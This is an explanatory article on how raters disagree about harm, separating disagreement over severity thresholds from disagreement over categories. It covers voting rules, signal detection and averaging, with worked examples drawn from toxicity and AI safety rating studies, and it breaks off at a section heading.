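# Disagreement over where harm begins: how to combine raters who draw the line at different severities

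## Severity, thresholds and categories of harm

Online platforms and AI developers ask people, known as raters or annotators, to judge whether comments, images and AI answers are harmful. They use these judgments to train classifiers and to decide what to take down. Raters often disagree, partly about what kinds of things are harmful and partly about how bad something must be before it counts. Two raters can share an idea of harm and still disagree about severity. Anyone who combines their judgments into a single decision has to settle on one threshold, and different methods of doing so give different results.

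Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, collected many such cases. They asked 17,280 people in the United States to rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan on a five-point scale from "Not at all toxic" to "Extremely toxic". Five people rated each comment. One tweet called its target "a weirdo making memes online all day like a little lunatic". Two raters found it very toxic, one moderately toxic, one slightly toxic and one not at all toxic. When Kumar and colleagues need a yes-or-no label, they count ratings of "Moderately toxic" and above as toxic, so this tweet is toxic by three votes to two.

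Two raters on opposite sides of that vote could read the tweet the same way, as a petty insult with no threat and no slur against a group. Both would rank it above a sarcastic remark and well below a death threat. One would still call it toxic and the other wouldn't, even though neither has missed anything in the tweet, because they disagree about how severe a remark must be to count as toxic.

### The threshold model

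The severity of an item is how bad it is on a scale of harm, say from 0 to 10. A rater flags an item by calling it harmful, and the rater's threshold is the severity at which they start to do so. Stricter raters have lower thresholds and flag more items. In this model, rater j flags an item of severity s exactly when s ≥ t_j, where t_j is the rater's threshold.

Threshold disagreement is the kind this model covers completely. The raters rank the items by severity in the same order but draw the line at different points, so a stricter rater flags everything a more lenient rater flags, plus some milder items.

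Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) use a looser version of the threshold model in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*. Each item has a true but unobserved severity, which each rater perceives in their own way. As the severity a rater perceives rises, the chance that they give a score of at least k never falls. Like item response theory, the statistics behind many standardized tests, the model assumes a single dimension of severity, but it drops that theory's assumption that all raters share one calibrated scale. The threshold model is the special case in which the chance of a flag jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point.

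Under the model, raters should disagree mostly about items of middling severity, because nobody disputes an item below the lowest threshold or above the highest. The data roughly fit. In a pilot study, Kumar and colleagues sorted comments by their score, from 0 to 1, on Perspective, Google's automatic toxicity classifier. Agreement among raters was 90% for scores below 0.1 and 80% for scores above 0.9, but only about 65% for scores between 0.5 and 0.6. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100, and ratings varied most for requests in the middle-to-high range of harm. Differing thresholds would produce this pattern, but so would other things. Scores have less room to vary near the ends of a scale, and items in the middle may be harder to judge.

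### Counting flags and choosing a quantile

Suppose that a platform acts on an item when at least a share q of its n raters flag it. The item then needs at least k flags, where k is qn rounded up to a whole number. Each rater flags an item if its severity is at or above their threshold, so an item gets at least k flags exactly when its severity reaches the k-th lowest threshold. The platform therefore behaves just like a single rater with that threshold, which is the q-quantile of the group's thresholds, the lowest value that at least a share q of them do not exceed.

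Common voting rules each apply one rater's threshold to every item. If a platform acts on any single flag, it applies the threshold of its strictest rater, and if it requires unanimity, it applies that of its most lenient rater. Majority vote among an odd number of raters applies the median threshold. With an even number, the higher of the two middle thresholds applies if action requires more than half of the votes, and the lower one applies if exactly half is enough.

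A required vote share therefore implicitly sets a severity threshold, which depends on who is voting. Even if a platform keeps the same majority rule for years, the threshold can move as stricter raters join or leave the pool.

If five raters have thresholds of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9, the lowest is 2, the median is 5 and the mean is 5.2. An item of severity 4.5 gets two flags, from the raters with thresholds of 2 and 4. An item of severity 5.1 gets a third flag, from the rater with a threshold of 5.

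| Rule | Line it applies | Item at 4.5 | Item at 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one flag (lowest threshold) | 2 | act | act |
| Majority vote (median threshold) | 5 | leave | act |
| Mean threshold | 5.2 | leave | leave |
| Unanimity (highest threshold) | 9 | leave | leave |

Every row has the same five raters and the same two items. A platform acts on both items if it follows its strictest rater, on one if it takes a vote, and on neither if it averages the thresholds.

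The mean is the only rule in the table that no count of flags can reproduce. Items at 5.1 and 5.3 receive the same three flags from the same three people, yet the mean threshold lies between them. To apply the mean, the platform has to know the raters' thresholds, or at least have scores from which to estimate them. Yes-or-no answers to a single item are not enough to determine them.

### When raters order the items differently

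Adjusting the threshold for harm can reconcile two raters only if they rank the items in the same order. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes raters who go by trigger words such as curses. It also repeats two examples of mistakes by automatic classifiers, which labelled "She looks like a horse" as harmless and "Oh, I feel like such an asshole now. Sorry, bud." as toxic.

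People can disagree in the same way over this pair. A rater who judges by swearing ranks the apology as more severe than the remark about the horse, while a rater who judges by contempt for a person ranks them the other way round. Whatever the first rater's threshold, that rater cannot flag the remark without also flagging the apology. This is category disagreement, in which raters differ about which features make an item harmful and so order the items differently. Each item then has a severity for each rater instead of a single s, and a vote share no longer corresponds to a threshold on any common scale. Two items may each get three flags out of five, but from different people and for different reasons.

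Differences in how raters describe an item are a weaker sign that they disagree about its severity. Kumar and colleagues also asked raters what kind of toxicity each comment contained, with labels such as insult, threat and identity attack. Among the comments that all five raters considered toxic, only 0.4% got the same set of labels from all five. Raters could choose several labels at once, so exact matches were bound to be rare. If one rater labels a comment "insult" and another labels it "identity attack", they may still consider it equally severe and disagree only about the label.

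Some groups of raters disagree almost entirely about thresholds. In *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a test of how language models treat disabled people, four raters with personal experience of disability scored 175 prompts for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Their median scores ranged from 2 to 4, a large gap on such a short scale, yet they ranked the categories of harm in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.99. That correlation compares whole categories, so the raters may still have ordered the prompts within each category quite differently.

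On a second task, two of the four raters labeled each AI answer as harmful or safe. Agreement was low, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.31 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was as low as 0.09 for answers that treated disabled people with pity. Different thresholds alone can lower agreement on yes-or-no labels. The very low kappa for pity may mean that the raters also had different ideas of what pity is, or that many of those answers fell between their thresholds.

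Members of larger and more varied groups seem to differ both in how strict they are and in how they rank harms by severity. In Li and colleagues' data, raters who leaned toward power and authority gave more weight to sexual content and less to harm to children than raters who leaned toward universalism and benevolence. Such interactions between the rater and the kind of harm were small but statistically significant.

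Research on emotion in text has found the same two layers of disagreement. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026) used one dataset with ratings from 0 to 3 to separate disagreement over whether an emotion is present from disagreement over its intensity among those who saw it. In another dataset, with 82 raters, they measured how many labels each person gives compared with others who read the same text. They separated this general breadth from how each person distinguishes particular neighboring emotions. General breadth resembles strictness about harm, while differences in distinguishing neighboring emotions resemble disagreement over categories. A single overall agreement score cannot separate the two, but statistical tests on suitable data can partly do so.

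### Response habit and tolerance

Flags show only the point at which a rater's answers switch from no to yes, and that point can differ between raters for different reasons. In the example, the rater at 4 flags an item at 5 and the rater at 6 lets it pass. They may perceive the same harm but have different response habits, meaning that they use rating scales differently. The first might use the upper half of any scale freely, while the second saves it for extreme cases. Or they may use the scale the same way and agree on how bad the item is, but differ in tolerance, which is a value. The second rater might believe that people should put up with harm of that size for the sake of open discussion.

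Flags alone cannot separate how a rater scores severity from how high a score the rater requires before flagging. Suppose rater j gives an item of severity s a personal score f_j(s), which rises with s, and flags the item when that score reaches a personal bar c_j. The rater's threshold t_j is then the severity at which f_j(s) = c_j. One rater may score every item at its true severity and flag from 6 upward, while another scores every item one point too low and flags from 5 upward. Both flag the same items, those with a true severity of 6 or more.

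Mishra and colleagues want analysts to separate how raters use the scale from how they respond to severity, because raters may have well-known response habits, such as preferring the ends of the scale or its middle. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw a similar distinction in the human feedback used to train language models. They separate measurement artifacts, which come from how a question is asked, from genuine preferences. They recommend repairing the questionnaire or screening the raters to deal with artifacts, but keeping answers that reflect genuine preferences and representing the differences among them. The same advice applies to thresholds, because correcting for a response habit gets closer to what the rater meant, while adjusting for a rater's tolerance overrules the rater's judgment.

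Researchers can detect tolerance by asking separately how severe a comment is and whether it should be removed, as Kumar and colleagues did. About 30% of their participants would not have removed any comment from an online platform. This alone is weak evidence of tolerance, because each person saw only 20 comments and many may have seen nothing very bad. But a tenth of that group, or about 3% of all participants, would have removed nothing even though they had rated at least one comment "Extremely toxic". They had used the highest score on the scale, so a habit of giving low scores cannot explain their choice.

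The same survey suggests that a person's threshold depends on the question. Participants said whether they would want to see a comment themselves and whether it should be allowed online at all. When they didn't want to see a comment, they wanted it removed from the platform in 70% of cases and would have allowed it in the other 30%. A threshold estimated from answers to "is this toxic?" is therefore poor evidence of what the same people would want a platform to delete.

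A rater's threshold may be low because of habit or tolerance, or because the rater knows something others don't and so sees more harm in an item. Whether that knowledge deserves deference is a separate question.

### Milder cases and new kinds

Psychologists have distinguished threshold from category to describe how concepts of harm change over time. In 2016 Nick Haslam, of the University of Melbourne, named the gradual widening of concepts such as abuse, bullying and trauma "concept creep". A concept expands vertically when it takes in milder cases, and horizontally when it takes in new kinds of case.

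*Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) uses bullying as an example. In the 1970s researchers used the word for intentional, repeated aggression against a child by a more powerful child. They later expanded it horizontally to include adults in workplaces, shunning and online conduct. They also expanded it vertically by dropping the requirements of repetition and intent and by counting acts against people of equal or higher power.

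Vertical growth corresponds to a falling threshold and horizontal growth to a change in the categories. The fit is good but depends on the choice of severity scale. A single cruel act is milder than a campaign of them, so dropping the requirement of repetition looks like lowering the threshold. Dropping the requirement of intent also looks that way to people who think intent adds to the harm, but it is horizontal growth for anyone who thinks accidental and deliberate hurt are different kinds of thing.

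Haslam studies change over decades, but people also differ at a single moment. McGrath and Haslam (2020), in *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale*, wrote short scenes and asked how far people agreed that each was an example of bullying, mental disorder, prejudice or trauma. In one, a saleswoman has asked her colleagues to stop playing practical jokes on her, and they sometimes still do. People who counted many scenes as bullying also tended to count many as trauma or prejudice. The correlations between the four concepts ran from 0.29 to 0.47, which suggests that people have a general tendency towards broad or narrow concepts of harm, but that it still varies considerably by topic. The scale deliberately includes both milder cases and new kinds of cases, so a high score can come from a low threshold or from wide categories.

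Findings on politics and education count against treating strictness as a fixed trait that a rater carries from one kind of material to the next. Politically liberal people held broader concepts of harm in McGrath and Haslam's studies, but liberals gave requests to an AI system lower harm ratings in Li and colleagues' data. Kumar and colleagues found that liberals and conservatives were about equally likely to call a comment toxic. *Do Concepts Creep to the Left and the Right?* reports evidence of broad concepts on the political right, for topics such as terrorism and sexual deviance. Results for education also vary. People with advanced degrees flagged more than people with a high school education in the comment survey, while more educated people gave lower ratings in *PluriHarms*. The comparison is rough because these studies differ in wording and sampling as well as in topic.

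The evidence that thresholds for harm have fallen over time is less certain than the idea's popularity suggests. According to *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024), studies of large bodies of text found that some concepts, including addiction and bullying, broadened within academic psychology. Studies of vertical growth, in which a concept expands to cover less severe cases, tested whether words appeared in less emotionally intense contexts over time. Their results were mixed for anxiety, depression, grief, stress and trauma. The emotional intensity of the surrounding words is also only an indirect measure of a threshold.

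Haslam and colleagues discuss more direct evidence from a meta-analysis of studies that applied successive editions of the DSM, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, to the same patients. Because the patients were the same, any rise in diagnoses must come from the criteria. The criteria did not generally loosen between the third edition of 1980 and the fifth of 2013, although they did expand for some conditions, including autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

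### Vague lines

The discussion so far has assumed that each rater draws a sharp line, but real raters are less consistent. Zhang and colleagues point out that one rater may give different answers to the same borderline comment on different occasions, which they attribute partly to rating scales that leave no room for "slightly toxic". Ghafouri and colleagues found that such inconsistency is skewed in a particular direction, so it does not cancel out across raters. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

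The model can allow for some vagueness if the chance of a flag rises gradually with severity. A common choice is a logistic curve, where rater j flags an item of severity s with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(s − t_j)/w)). The threshold t_j is now the severity at which the rater flags half the time, and w measures how blurred the line is. With w = 0.5, the rater whose threshold is 5 flags the item at 5.1 about 55% of the time and the item at 4.5 about 27% of the time.

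If all five raters in the example have equally vague thresholds and waver independently, a majority flags the item at 5.1 about 56% of the time and the item at 4.5 about 22% of the time. With sharp thresholds, those figures were 100% and 0%. The vagueness makes almost no difference for an item at 8, because four of the five thresholds lie well below it.

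## How to tell which kind of disagreement the raters have

The basic test is to compare the raters' rankings of the items separately from their overall score levels, because threshold disagreement doesn't change the rankings and category disagreement does. The table shows made-up scores from three raters for five messages, from 0 (harmless) to 10 (extremely harmful).

| Message | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
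|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic remark | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Friendly message full of swearing | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Petty insult | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Slur | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Death threat | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Average | 5.6 | 3.6 | 4.6 |

A and B put the messages in the same order, but A scores each one two points higher. Their rank correlation, which compares orders and ignores levels, is 1. The rank correlation between A and C is only 0.3, because C puts the friendly swearing at the top. C's average is closer to A's than B's is, so anyone who compared only averages would wrongly conclude that C matches A better than B does.

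A weaker version of the test uses only flags. Suppose each rater flags every message they score at 5 or more. B flags the slur and the threat, and A flags both plus the petty insult. A and C look equally strict because they flag three messages each, but only A flags the petty insult and only C flags the friendly message. Two raters with sharp thresholds and a shared ranking never cross like this, with each flagging a message the other doesn't. Frequent crossings therefore suggest category disagreement, unless the raters are wavering over borderline items.

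Both versions need pairs of raters who have judged many of the same items, which large datasets often lack. Neither version can show why one rater's scores are higher overall than another's. The two-point gap between A and B could come from a habit in how they use the scale, or A could really see more harm in every message.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory makes a similar separation when there is an accepted answer to which items are harmful. It uses each rater's hit rate H, which is the share of harmful items they flag, and false alarm rate F, which is the share of harmless items they flag. A stricter rater has a higher H and a higher F, while a rater who is better at telling harmful items from harmless ones has a higher H at the same F.

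The theory assumes that harmful and harmless items form two overlapping bell curves on a scale of perceived harm, and that the rater flags everything above some point. Huang and Ferreira (2020), in *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments*, set out the two standard measures:

- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity is the distance between the two curves. The criterion is the position of the rater's line relative to the midpoint between them, and a lower value means a stricter rater.

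In *Learning to detect sexism*, König and Heine (2023) showed 73 people a video about subtle sexism, overt sexism or, as a control, conspiracy theories. The participants then rated how sexist a set of statements were on a seven-point scale, and ratings of 5 or more counted as flags. Those who watched the overt sexism video flagged 74.3% of the sexist statements and 43.1% of the others. The control group flagged 65.9% and 30.4%.

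| Group | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt sexism video | 0.653 | −0.174 | 0.83 | −0.24 |
| Control | 0.410 | −0.513 | 0.92 | 0.05 |

The first group caught more sexism, but only because it flagged more of everything. Its criterion was lower and its sensitivity no better.

The results for the video on subtle sexism are less clear. The group that watched it flagged 87.8% of the sexist statements and 39.7% of the others, which gives a d′ of 1.43. König and Heine compared the groups over all possible cut-offs, using the probability that a sexist statement gets a higher rating than a non-sexist one. This probability was 0.80 for the subtle sexism group and 0.76 for the control group, and the difference was not significant. They concluded that the video had made people more willing to call statements sexist without making them more accurate. With so few participants, the experiment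 could have missed a real improvement.

Expert raters had decided beforehand which statements were sexist, which limits what the method can show about harm. A participant with a consistent but different idea of sexism would get a low sensitivity score (d′), just like one who was guessing. A low score can therefore indicate category disagreement with the experts.

The method also assumes that a rater's line can move while sensitivity stays the same. Researchers can check this by having AI models judge the same items under different instructions. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) measured how well 13 models refused unsafe requests while answering safe ones. The average criterion rose from 0.30 when instructions stressed refusing to 0.55 when they stressed answering, and it rose in every model. Average sensitivity stayed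 between about 2.2 and 2.5 whatever the instructions stressed, though sensitivity differed greatly between models.

In *Represented but misread* (2026), language models were told that either 20% or 80% of a set of texts were written by AI, then judged whether each one was. In the 14 comparisons where the models' answers had room to change, the criterion shifted reliably every time, while sensitivity shifted reliably in only three. For these models, at least, the two measures are roughly separate.

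### Hateful or merely offensive

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) is the most direct attempt to find threshold disagreement in hate speech data. It uses HateXplain, a public dataset of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified their choice.

The three annotators disagreed about nearly half of the posts in the training portion (48.7%). In the test portion they disagreed about 950 posts, and on 405 of these (42.6%) their votes were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive". Muhumuza and colleagues read this as a sign that annotators agree a post is bad but have different thresholds for hate. The other 545 posts, a majority, each had at least one vote for "normal".

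The words annotators highlighted are some evidence that careless reading did not cause their disagreements. For each pair who disagreed over one of the 405 posts, Muhumuza and colleagues divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number either had. This overlap was at least 0.3 for 73.1% of the pairs and above 0.5 for 58.2%. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels. Average overlap was about the same for pairs who chose different labels (0.586) as for pairs who chose the same one (0.568). If careless reading had caused the disagreements, the pairs who disagreed should have overlapped less.

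Shared highlights are weaker evidence about thresholds, because "hateful" and "offensive" may be two kinds of speech instead of two degrees of one thing. On a common definition, hate speech attacks people as members of a group, while an offensive post may be merely crude. Two annotators who highlight the same slur and agree on how bad the post is could still disagree about its category, if one thinks it attacks a group and the other thinks it just insults one person.

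The study's main statistical test, a chi-square test, doesn't settle the matter either. Raters disagreed on 67.9% of posts labelled offensive, compared with 50.5% for hate speech and 35.5% for normal posts. These rates differ by more than chance would explain, but the test doesn't show whether 405 out of 950 is an unusually large share for the boundary between hateful and offensive. If the labels do form a scale, "offensive" is in the middle, where a dissenting vote can be for a more severe or a less severe label. Random errors alone could then produce more disagreement there.

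Muhumuza and colleagues also trained three versions of BERT, a language model, to classify the posts. The first learned from majority labels. The second learned from vote shares, so a two-to-one split counted as 67% and 33%. The third learned to predict the labels of each of 106 annotators separately, then averaged those predictions to classify each post.

| Result on test posts | Majority labels | Vote shares | Per annotator |
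|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy, disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy, splits between hateful and offensive only | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Accuracy, disputed posts labelled offensive | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong on hateful/offensive splits | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

All three did much worse on disputed posts. The version trained on majority labels was also the most confident when it was wrong, which matters if a platform uses confidence to decide which posts a person should review. But we can't tell from these results why the annotators disagreed. Accuracy means matching the majority label, and on a two-to-one post a different set of three annotators might well have produced another majority. A classifier given only the text can't predict which majority a post received, whether the cause of the disagreement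 is thresholds, categories or noise. The per-annotator version had a further handicap. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the imitations at the end can erase the minority views they had learned.

They also acknowledge that three annotators per post are too few to tell a sincere judgment from noise, since the odd one out may have misread the post. They propose replacing the two labels with a scale of harm, such as 1 to 5, and predict that this would reduce disagreement at the boundary. A scale would also make the ranking test possible, if the same annotators scored many of the same posts. If "hateful" and "offensive" are degrees of one thing, annotators who disagreed over the labels should rank the posts in a similar order.

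### Measuring how scores follow severity

With a graded scale, analysts can check whether a rater gives higher scores to worse items. Mishra and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, built two measures for this. Both use their model of perceived severity and assume that a worse item never seems milder to any rater.

Nobody can observe true severity, so the measures need a yes-or-no reference for each item. One option is the verdict of trained raters who follow written guidelines. The other is the crowd's scores, excluding those from the person or group under study and counting scores above some boundary as a yes.

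The monotonic precision area measures whether each step up the rater's scale means more harm. For every score s, the analyst finds its precision, the share of items with that score that are harmful according to the reference. The analyst then goes through the lower scores in turn, each time subtracting the highest precision reached so far, and adds up the differences:

Y(s) = Σ [precision(s) − max(precision(0), …, precision(i))], summed over i from 0 to s − 1

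The measure is the area under Y divided by the largest possible area. Suppose a rater's scores from 0 to 4 have precisions of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. The values of Y are then 0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.4 and 2.3. These add up to 3.5 out of a possible 6, so the result is 0.58. If the fourth precision were 0.6, so that precision rose at every step, the result would be 0.67.

The weighted recall area measures how well the rater separates harmful items from harmless ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as failures. To calculate it, the analyst multiplies, for each score, the share of harmful items that got that score by the share of harmless items that got a lower one, then adds up the products.

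Both measures depend on the order of the scores, so they can miss a difference in level. If a rater scores every item one point higher and all the scores still fit on the scale, neither measure changes. The measures can change when scores bunch together. In simulations, Mishra and colleagues shifted some of the raters' scores downward, which barely affected the precision area but lowered the recall area. Other simulated raters gave severe items random scores above zero and everything else a zero, which left the recall area almost unchanged but sharply lowered the precision area.

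Mishra and colleagues then compared demographic groups that had rated the harm in AI-generated images from 0 to 4. Measured against guidelines, Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest precision areas, but their recall areas were similar to those of other groups. They separated harmful from harmless images about as well as the other groups did, but their finer distinctions in severity matched the guidelines less closely.

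When the rest of the crowd was the reference, Black groups scored lowest on both measures. This suggests they ordered the images differently from other raters, which a difference in threshold alone wouldn't produce. Noise is an unlikely explanation, because Black raters agreed with one another more than with everyone else (0.257 against 0.230 on a standard agreement scale). Black groups did not score lowest when the guidelines were the reference. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the guidelines may have covered harms to marginalized groups better than the crowd's collective judgment did.

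They also reanalyzed the toxicity ratings that Kumar and colleagues collected, again with the rest of the crowd as the reference. Precision areas were lower in groups for whom religion was important and in LGBTQ+ groups, and raters aged 18 to 24 did best on the two measures combined. These results show where a group's ordering differs from the reference, but not why it differs or which of the two is right.

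In the image data, each group's score for an image was the one its members chose most often, which hides differences in threshold within the group. To find threshold disagreement, an analyst would have to check the raters' average scores as well as the two measures. Raters who do equally well on both measures but have different averages are good candidates for this kind of disagreement.

### Inferring each rater's rules

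The measures so far use only scores and flags. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, also use what the texts contain. Most of them work at Apple. They fit a simple model to each rater's past labels to recover the implicit rules that the rater seems to follow, and call the result an Annotator Policy Model. The aim is to distinguish three sources of disagreement that call for different remedies:

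- Mistakes, when raters misunderstand the task. The remedy is better training and quality control.
- Ambiguous policy, when the written rules allow more than one reading. The remedy is clearer rules.
- Plural values, when raters hold different views of what is harmful. This calls for deliberation about whose views should count.

The second and third can overlap, since clarifying an ambiguous rule often means choosing between values.

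An AI model first turns each text into a list of concepts that are present or absent, such as a mention of ammunition. A second, much simpler model then predicts the rater's labels from these concepts. One version gives each concept a weight of zero or more and flags the text when the total is high enough. The other learns rules such as "flag if concepts X and Y are both present". For five AI raters, these models correctly predicted between 71% and 83% of labels on new texts. When the researchers told one AI rater to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, the fitted models recovered this known difference.

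The method proved useful on DICES, a set of 350 conversations with an AI system that 123 people each rated for safety. Raters were supposed to judge only the AI's reply, but some consistently flagged conversations in which the user had written something harmful and the AI had replied safely. These raters would look strict if we only counted their flags, but they had misunderstood the task, so adjusting their threshold would not correct their ratings.

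Other raters flagged replies that changed the subject without rejecting what the user had said, a case the instructions didn't clearly cover. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the AI responded warmly before moving on to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to consider this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

Annotator Policy Models detect category disagreement better than threshold disagreement. They treat each concept as either present or absent, so a vague threat and a detailed one can look identical. If a strict rater flags both and a lenient rater flags only the detailed one, the models may represent the lenient rater as caring less about threats in general.

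The weighted version can represent a threshold in one limited sense. Its prediction amounts to flagging a text when

b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … > 0

where each x is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, each w is that concept's weight, and b is a starting value, normally negative. Suppose that two raters both give threats and slurs a weight of 2, but b is −1.5 for one and −3.5 for the other. The first flags any text with a threat or a slur, and the second flags only texts with both. They weigh the concepts identically and differ only in how much it takes to make them flag something, which is threshold disagreement.

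The standard comparison would miss this, because Oesterling and colleagues compare weighted models by listing the concepts with positive weights, and those lists would be the same. The rule-based version would give one rater the rule "threat or slur" and the other "threat and slur", which looks like a difference in rules. An analyst interested in thresholds should also compare the starting values and weights. Even then, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge, the models show what raters disagree about but not why.

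### Mixed cases and repeat ratings

Raters often disagree about a single item for several reasons at once. For *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), a dataset of Reddit comments, annotators answered detailed questions about what each comment implied. They later reviewed their disagreements on 47 English comments and sorted them by cause. Some were slips, some were different answers that were both correct, and some came from different but defensible readings. Few seemed impossible to reconcile. About two-fifths of the comments had more than one cause of disagreement, counting all the questions about a comment together. The sample is small, and the annotators were judging their own work and could see everyone's answers.

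Threshold and category disagreement can also occur together. One rater may be stricter than another about insults and more lenient about sexual jokes. Their overall averages could then be equal even though they disagree on almost every item, in opposite directions for the two kinds of harm. Comparing their ratings separately for each kind shows both gaps, and the ranking test still applies within each kind. With enough items, a statistical model can estimate each rater's general strictness and how much it differs for particular kinds of harm.

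Separating lasting differences between raters from wavering by individual raters requires the same people to rate the same items again. Suppose one rater flags an item with probability p, another flags it with probability q, and all their answers are independent. The two disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). When they rate the item again, the first rater contradicts their own earlier answer with probability 2p(1 − p), and the second does so with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these last two probabilities from the probability that the raters disagree leaves (p − q)², which is zero only if they are equally likely to flag the item.

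With the vague thresholds from the previous section and w = 0.5, two raters who both have a threshold of 5 disagree half the time on an item of severity 5. But each also contradicts their own earlier answer half the time, so they have no lasting disagreement. Raters with thresholds of 4 and 6 disagree 79% of the time on the same item and contradict themselves only 21% of the time. The 58-percentage-point difference comes from their thresholds. These two pairs can't be told apart from a single round of ratings on that item. Over many items, the same rater is always more likely to flag if the disagreement is about thresholds, whereas if it is about categories, which rater is more likely to flag depends on the item.

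Having annotators rate the same texts twice can change which kind of disagreement they appear to have. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Annotators had barely agreed in the first round, which would normally suggest that they ranked the texts by different features. In the second round, the two annotators' scores had a correlation of 0.68, higher than the correlation between either annotator's first and second scores. Part of the improvement may be statistical, because many of the texts had very large initial gaps between scores, and such gaps tend to shrink on a second rating because some of them arose by chance.

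Hate speech researchers have rarely compared raters with their own earlier answers. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) recommends doing so, especially on subjective tasks where people are likely to disagree, and reports no known earlier example in hate speech research. The second round should come late enough for raters to have forgotten their first answers, since remembering them would make raters seem more consistent than they are.

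## Averaging the raters

Averaging is the most familiar way to combine raters who draw the line at different severities. Each rater scores an item, and the platform acts when the mean score reaches a cut-off. Every rater has the same weight, since a one-point increase from any one of n raters raises the mean by 1/n. The size of each score also matters, so a rater who finds an item appalling raises the mean more than one who finds it slightly unpleasant.

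Averaging also reduces error. Suppose each score is the item's severity plus an error with variance σ², and the raters' errors are independent. The mean of n scores then has an error variance of σ²/n. If one rater is typically off by 2 points, the mean of four raters is typically off by 1 point and the mean of 16 by half a point. Averaging does not remove errors that raters share. If any two raters' errors have a correlation of ρ, the mean's error variance is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]. With ρ = 0.25, the typical error in this example never falls below 1 point, however many raters there are.

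In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) analyzed 1.25 million news comments that several raters had judged. One rater drawn at random flagged only about 60% of the comments that most of the other raters called toxic. Noise also hid part of the link between toxic comments and toxic replies. When Yue and Vance took the majority label from all of a comment's raters, a reply to a toxic comment was 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as a reply to any other comment. The ratio fell to 2.10 with three raters per comment and to 1.63 with one. These results favor asking more raters, whichever rule combines their answers.

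A published average also keeps information that a yes-or-no label discards. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) converted the share of annotators who called each comment toxic into a majority label. A comment that six of ten annotators called toxic then gets the same label as one that all ten did. Anyone who has the shares can choose a stricter or more lenient cut-off later without having the comments rated again.

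### Two kinds of average

"Average" can mean either the mean of the raters' severity scores or the share of raters who flag an item, and the two can lead to different decisions. In Kumar and colleagues' survey, 60% of raters flagged the tweet about "a weirdo making memes", so a majority rule counts it as toxic. If the scale's five answers are numbered from 0 to 4, the tweet's ratings are 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and their mean is 1.8. A cut-off of 2 ("moderately toxic") on the mean therefore does not count it as toxic.

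The share is an average of ones and zeros, but a cut-off on it is one of the quantile rules from the first section. For the five raters in that section, with thresholds of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9, a cut-off of 0.5 puts the line at 5, 0.7 puts it at 6 and 0.9 puts it at 9. The mean threshold is 5.2, and no cut-off on the share can put the line there.

A cut-off on the mean severity score can average the raters' thresholds. Suppose each of five raters flags an item when their own score reaches 5, and stricter raters give every item higher scores. A rater with threshold t_j gives an item of severity s a score of s − t_j + 5.

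| Severity | The five raters' scores | Mean score | Median score | Share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 7.5, 5.5, 4.5, 3.5, 0.5 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 0.4 |
| 5.1 | 8.1, 6.1, 5.1, 4.1, 1.1 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 0.6 |
| 5.3 | 8.3, 6.3, 5.3, 4.3, 1.3 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 0.6 |

With a cut-off of 5 on the mean score, the platform takes no action on the item at 5.1 but acts on the one at 5.3. With a cut-off of 5 on the median score, or with a majority vote, it acts on both. Only the mean of severity scores is therefore a real alternative to the median.

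Even then, the raters' strictness has to affect their scores. If all five scored every item at its true severity and differed only in how much harm they tolerate, the mean score would be s whatever their thresholds. The platform would have to ask for their thresholds and average those instead.

### How Civil Comments and Perspective use the share

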